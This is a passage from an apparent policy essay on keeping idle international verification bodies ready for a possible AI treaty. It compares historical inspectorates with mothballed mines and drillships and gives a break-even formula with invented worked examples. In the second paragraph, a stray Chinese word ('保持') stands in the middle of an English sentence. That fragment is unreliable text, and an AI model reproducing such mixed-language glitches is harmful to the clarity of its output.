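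Most of the bodies that kept a sizeable staff had other work to do. The IAEA distributed isotopes and fellowships, and the test-ban organisation supplies data to tsunami warning centres. Gray noted in 2018 that organisations can persist by taking on missions outside their founding charter, even when they do nothing in their original field. In her 2026 brief, she describes a similar change at the World Bank. The Marshall Plan had largely taken over the Bank's job of financing reconstruction, and in the 1950s the Bank made a narrow range of loans for infrastructure and energy. Under George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, it turned to development and built its lending around economic research.

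The World Bank thrived, but as a different institution. A similar change would be a poor result for governments that had kept a body for future verification. A body can保持 its ability to verify more easily if its other work uses the same skills. A seismologist who analyses earthquakes for a tsunami centre practises reading the kind of signal that a bomb test produces, while a Swiss officer carrying messages at Panmunjom got no practice at searching trains. An AI body that promoted AI in schools and hospitals during the years when it had little to verify might survive but be useless as an inspectorate.

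Exercises preserved skills more directly. The Group of Scientific Experts ran three large trials, each harder than the last. UNMOVIC trained inspectors while it was still barred from Iraq and had them at work there within three weeks of the Security Council's ultimatum. The Syria mission, by contrast, had to borrow most of its staff from organisations that did related work every day.

Even with practice, every body that needed to enter a country depended on whoever controlled the site to let it in, including when the accused government could not stop the investigation from starting. A few investigators gathered evidence without entering. The test-ban network monitors from stations in other countries, the Moscow Mechanism's experts interview refugees, and the North Korea panel tracked ships and bank accounts. AI inspectors would have fewer substitutes for access to a site.

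Gray separates two reasons why an organisation produces little. Its members may not want it to act, or it may lack the staff and skills to do what they want. She warns that extra resources cannot settle disagreements among members. Exercises and training address a lack of capacity. In Korea the inspectors mainly lacked permission, and a bigger budget would have put more officers at the same railway station without allowing them to inspect more.

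### The bodies nobody remembers

These eleven cases make keeping an idle body look better than it probably is. Revived bodies get official histories and conference papers, while those that fade away may leave only a yearbook entry. Suppose governments left 100 monitoring bodies idle and later revived ten. If historians wrote about all ten but only five of the others, a reader would conclude that two-thirds of idle bodies are revived, when the true figure was one in ten.

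The broader counts are less encouraging than the case histories. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist, and nearly 38% of the economic organisations in Gray's sample were zombies. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which became the OECD, is famous partly because its recovery was unusual.

Private industry offers another comparison. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, tracked 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Owners closed 213 of them at least once, and 26 of those reopened. Many of the closed mines had run out of ore or flooded, so the fairer comparison is with mines that closed because they were unprofitable. There were 86 such closures and ten reopenings for economic reasons. Many mines closed in 1997, the last year of the data, and some may have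 reopened later. Still, most of the unprofitable mines that closed stayed closed, even though an owner can reopen a mine without the agreement of rival states.

The same bias affects estimates of how well idle bodies perform. Governments are more likely to revive a body that still looks usable, so the performance of revived bodies is weak evidence of the condition of the rest.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because when governments close a body, nobody can count the crises it would have handled. The UN dismissed its biological inspectors for Iraq in 2007, and any harm from that decision may never become visible. This is a reason not to treat the broader counts as proof that closure was right, but it doesn't make the famous revivals typical.

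### A break-even rule

A government can set out the choice as a yearly sum. It should keep the body for another year if

p × (s × B + K − R) > u + c

where:

- p is the chance that governments need the body during the year
- s is the chance that the idle body works when they call on it
- B is the value of being ready at once, compared with being ready after a delay
- K is the cost of building a new body
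- R is the cost of restarting the idle one
- u is the yearly upkeep
- c is the yearly credibility cost, in lost trust and false assurance

Governments pay u and c every year. They get the benefits only in a year when they need the body, so p multiplies everything on the left. In that year they avoid the cost of setting up a new body but pay to restart the old one, and if it works they also gain B.

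The two examples below are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. In both, p is 5%, so governments need the body about once in twenty years. The chance that it works, s, is 0.5, and c is zero.

The first body, which is fully staffed, costs 12 a year to keep, and restarting it would cost 40 less than building a new one. It is needed in only one year out of twenty, so to justify its upkeep it must be worth 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240 in that year. The saving on rebuilding covers 40 of this. The other 200 must come from being ready, and since the body works only half the time, the benefit of readiness when it does work (B) must exceed 400.

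The second is a small cell that has an upkeep of 1 and would save 10 on rebuilding. It has to be worth 20 in the year it is needed. The saving covers half of that, so B must exceed 20.

The cell's upkeep is a twelfth of the larger body's, but its threshold is a twentieth, because the saving on rebuilding covers a larger share of its cost. The cell is not twenty times better, however, because B would be smaller for it too, since five people cannot inspect thirty data centres next month. It is more useful to compare each body's threshold with what that body could do on the day governments called on it.

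A 5% chance of need in a given year is plausible. Governments used the Secretary-General's Mechanism in two different years between 1990, when its guidelines were agreed, and 2026. The Fact-Finding Commission took two cases in 34 years. Both rates are between 5% and 6% a year, but they understate need, because in many wars people needed facts and nobody called on either body.

The answer depends heavily on p. If p is 1%, B must exceed 2,320 for the first body and 180 for the second. If p is 10%, the thresholds fall to 160 and zero. The second threshold is zero because the cell's expected saving on rebuilding alone covers its upkeep.

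The rule also slightly overstates the value of keeping an idle body, because it counts the whole saving on rebuilding even when the body fails. That is right only if governments can still repair the failed body for R. If it is worthless and they have to build a new one, the left side becomes p × (s × (B + K) − R). This raises the first threshold from 400 to 460 (with K at 60 and R at 20) and the second from 20 to 32 (with K at 12 and R at 2).

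Access can matter far more than this. The chance s depends on whether the staff can do the job and whether anyone lets them in. Suppose inspectors would do good work nine times out of ten once admitted, but would be admitted only one time in five. Then s is 0.18, and the first body's threshold rises to about 1,100. Perfect training could raise s only to 0.2.

### What happens when nobody practises

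An AI body's skills would probably not last long, because advances in AI make inspection methods obsolete within a couple of years. If s halves every two years without exercises and the other numbers stay the same, the thresholds double every two years.

| Years without exercises | s | B must exceed, full staff | B must exceed, small cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 800 | 40 |
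| 4 | 0.125 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 3,200 | 160 |

The halving is an assumption, and it would be too pessimistic for a nuclear inspectorate, since uranium behaves the same way every year. For AI, the table may even be too optimistic, because restarting would become more expensive as staff left and tests went out of date. If R rose until it equalled K, the cell's threshold after four years would be 160 instead of 80.

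This also gives a rough value for exercises. Suppose a cell's readiness is worth 100. After four idle years, s has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, which reduces the body's expected value by 0.05 × 0.375 × 100, or about 1.9 a year. By then, governments could sensibly spend up to that much a year to prevent the decline, which is nearly twice the cell's basic upkeep. It is therefore probably a mistake to keep paying salaries but cut the exercises.

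Exercises cannot prevent all of the decline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder. A team might practice counting chips every year while the number needed to train a forbidden model falls sharply. The body also needs people to research new methods, as the Group of Scientific Experts did between its trials.

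### Why it can pay to wait before closing

Economists have studied the same problem in mines, factories and ships. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a standard model in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The owner of a working project can keep running it, mothball it or scrap it. Mothballing means stopping work but maintaining the equipment, which costs less than operating, though restarting takes a lump sum. An owner who scraps the project has to pay the full price of a new one to return.

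In Dixit and Pindyck's model, the owner of a project keeps running it for a while after it starts losing money. If he stops today and prices recover next month, he has saved one month's loss but must pay to restart. If he carries on, he takes the loss but learns which way prices are going, and he can still stop later. He closes only when the losses are too large for the hope of recovery to justify. The more it costs to reopen, the larger the losses he should accept before closing.

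The same reasoning makes him slow to reopen. He should wait until prices are well above his running costs, or he may pay for a restart just before they fall again. Between the closing and reopening prices he leaves things as they are, and this range widens as prices become less predictable. Economists call the effect hysteresis.

Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied the model to large drillships after the oil price crash of 2014. A working ship cost $125,000 a day to run, but they estimated that its owner should have kept it working until it earned about $69,000 a day. Reactivating an idle ship made sense once daily earnings reached about $203,000, and buying a new ship once they reached about $384,000. Below about $61,000, an idle ship was worth scrapping. Rates at the end of 2018 averaged about $114,000, so idle ships should have stayed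 idle.

High costs of return do not always favour mothballing, however. For drillships, Martin and Brandão assume that a new ship costs $346.5 million, reactivating an idle one costs $60 million and maintaining it costs about $5.5 million a year. They calculate that scrapping becomes better than storage if reactivation costs more than about $85 million or upkeep more than about $7 million a year. Storage also pays only if earnings are volatile enough, because an owner who expects little change has no reason to keep an idle ship.

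For an international body, a high cost of building a new one (K) is therefore a reason to keep the old one. A high cost of restarting (R) is a reason to hesitate before letting an active body go dormant, but it weakens the case for keeping a body that is already dormant. Both costs might be high for an AI inspectorate, since it would be slow to create and would quickly become outdated. The sensible choices would then be to keep it working at some level or to close it, and the worst would be to keep paying for it while it does no work.

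The yearly break-even rule leaves out part of the value of waiting, because it covers only the coming year. Suppose that readiness in the full-staff example is worth 300, below the threshold of 400. Keeping the body then brings an expected benefit of 9.5 for an upkeep of 12, a loss of 2.5. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that treaty talks begin next year and raise p to 30%. The body would then be worth 57 a year for the same upkeep, a gain of 45. A 20% chance of gaining 45 is worth 9, which is more than the loss of 2.5, so governments should keep the body for another year if they could not rebuild it cheaply once the talks began. If there were no prospect of talks, they should close it.

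Real mine owners seem to behave somewhat as the theory predicts. Moel and Tufano found strong evidence of hysteresis in the gold mines they studied, and closures depended on the level and volatility of the gold price as well as each mine's costs. But the chance of an AI treaty isn't published the way the gold price is, so an official who wants to save a favourite institution can always say that talks are imminent.

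Skills are also harder to preserve than equipment. In Dixit's 1989 model, a firm is either active or idle, and an idle firm must pay the full cost of entry to restart. An AI body that stopped testing models for five years might be closer to that idle firm than to a mothballed drillship.

### Why credibility is the hardest cost to estimate

Unlike upkeep, the credibility cost c does not appear in a budget, but it can change whether a body is worth keeping. If c is 3, the yearly cost of the full-staff body rises from 12 to 15, and B must exceed 520 instead of 400. The same c raises the small cell's threshold from 20 to 140, so a body that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive if it misleads people.

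Dimitrov's *Hostage to Norms* (2005) makes a strong case that keeping a weak body can do harm. He studied the UN Forum on Forests, in which every state takes part. He argues that governments feel bound to support environmental cooperation and so cannot walk away from failed initiatives. This leaves hollow institutions that make people sceptical about global governance in general. He adds that governments sometimes design "decoy" institutions to prevent real rules. In an interview with the Ecopolitics Podcast, he explained that governments can point to the empty institution and say they have already established something.

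This harm is hard to measure because it consists mostly of things that did not happen, such as a treaty that ministers never negotiated because a forum already existed. Measuring it would require knowing what they would have done without the forum. Governments that did not want forest rules might have avoided them anyway, in which case the forum was a result of their reluctance and did almost no damage to credibility.

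Keeping a weak body can also harm other institutions. If an AI body misses a violation, governments may trust chemical or nuclear inspectors a little less, and no budget office would count that against the AI body. Governments went on creating monitors after those in Korea and Indochina failed, but nobody knows which peacetime agreements Washington was slower to propose because of those failures.

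The value of c may also be large for years and then disappear, because a dormant body with a grand name gives false assurance only until the first crisis exposes its weakness. c could even be negative if the body does modest work well and governments come to trust it, as a few came to trust the IAEA through its early visits to small reactors.

Since nobody can estimate c well, it is more practical to work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. For the small cell with readiness worth 100, the expected benefit is 0.05 × (50 + 10) = 3 and the upkeep is 1, so keeping it is worthwhile as long as c is below 2. Officials can then debate whether the false assurance does more than $2 million of harm a year. They may still disagree, but this is easier to judge than the value of trust.

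Governments can also reduce c by calling a body a methods group rather than an AI verification agency, a name that invites people to believe somebody is verifying AI. Regularly publishing what a body can and cannot do would help too. UNODA's yearly test of how many rostered experts respond is a good start, but it would reassure outsiders more if the results were shared beyond the governments concerned.

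### Ways of keeping a body

Governments can maintain an international body at levels between a full agency and nothing, much as drillship owners do with idle ships. In warm stacking, part of the crew stays on board, while in cold stacking everyone leaves. A warm ship costs more to maintain and less to reactivate, and owners use warm stacking for shorter waits. According to Martin and Brandão, 34 of the 52 idle drillships in December 2018 were warm and 18 were cold.

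| Choice | Nearest example | What lasts | What goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | UN inspectors for Iraq | Teams that can leave within days | The best people, and members' patience with the bill |
| Small cell | IAEA safeguards office in 1959 | Rules, methods, contacts | Capacity for a large job |
| Roster | UN chemical and biological roster | Names, laboratories, legal trigger | Availability and teamwork |
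| Archive only | The Iraq inspectors' files after 2007 | Records | People who can interpret them |
| Merger | Western European Union's satellite centre | Equipment and the task | Independence and priority |

A full staff makes sense when governments expect to need it soon and know roughly where. UNMOVIC had one country to study and could plan its first visits. An AI body waiting for an unspecified treaty would struggle to give sixty people comparable work. It would also cost $12 million a year, which would be justified only if B were in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

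A small cell is the cheapest arrangement that still pays someone to keep methods current. It could rewrite tests as models change, run a yearly exercise in a volunteer's data centre and maintain agreements with institutes that might lend staff. It is politically vulnerable, because organisations with small secretariats cease to exist more often, and if two or three of the staff come from one country, rivals will treat the cell as that country's office.

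A roster adds experts at little cost because their employers pay the salaries. This works for toxicologists, who mostly work in public laboratories. Many of the best AI specialists work for the companies they would have to inspect, and they may have signed nondisclosure agreements. An AI roster would have to rely heavily on universities and national institutes or accept conflicts of interest that the chemical roster largely avoids. A roster also needs someone to run it, so in practice it is kept alongside a small cell.

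Keeping only an archive gives up nearly all readiness, but u and c are both close to zero, and the records may be impossible to recreate. That is a good reason to preserve a series of incident reports even if the body that collected them closes. It is a weaker reason to preserve inspection manuals, which go out of date quickly in AI. Some files, such as test questions for dangerous AI abilities, would also need guarding, as the Iraq inspectors' weapons documents did.

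Merging a verification unit into a larger body can spread the cost of offices and administration and give the staff other work. Gray observes that in CARICOM, the Caribbean group, much of the activity has moved into specialised agencies, some with clearer mandates and more capacity than CARICOM itself. A verification unit could likewise do well inside a larger body. But it could also close because its parent had a bad year, however likely it was to be needed soon. Moel and Tufano found that owners' decisions to shut a mine depended partly on how profitable their other mines and businesses were.

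A fixed review date can be added to any of these. Kim and Bridgewater (2025), in *Environmental treaties are paralysed*, want governments to set up a standing process to judge whether environmental treaties and related bodies are still fit for purpose. A review of a single AI body could check how many experts answered the last call-out, how the last exercise went and whether any government had come closer to admitting inspectors. Gray recommends comparing an organisation with its own past record, since bodies with different jobs are active at different rates. One exercise a year may be normal for a standby inspectorate, but it may be a sign of decline in one that used to hold four.

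The review date should depend on how fast AI changes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the time limit in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union set at fifteen years, with a possible five-year extension. The Soviet Union collapsed well before the fifteen years were up. If an unexercised AI body loses half its chance of working every two years, it would have almost no chance of working by a review at fifteen years. A review every two years would be more useful, with an earlier one if treaty talks began or failed.

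Governments would also have to decide what happens if they cannot agree at the review. If the body closes unless everyone renews it, a single opponent can end it, as Russia did with the North Korea panel, but a body that continues until everyone agrees to close it may linger for decades. One compromise is to let the legal mandate and archive continue automatically while the staff budget needs a majority vote. A hostile member could not then end the parts that are hard to renegotiate, and the governments paying for the staff would have to decide regularly whether they were still worth the money.
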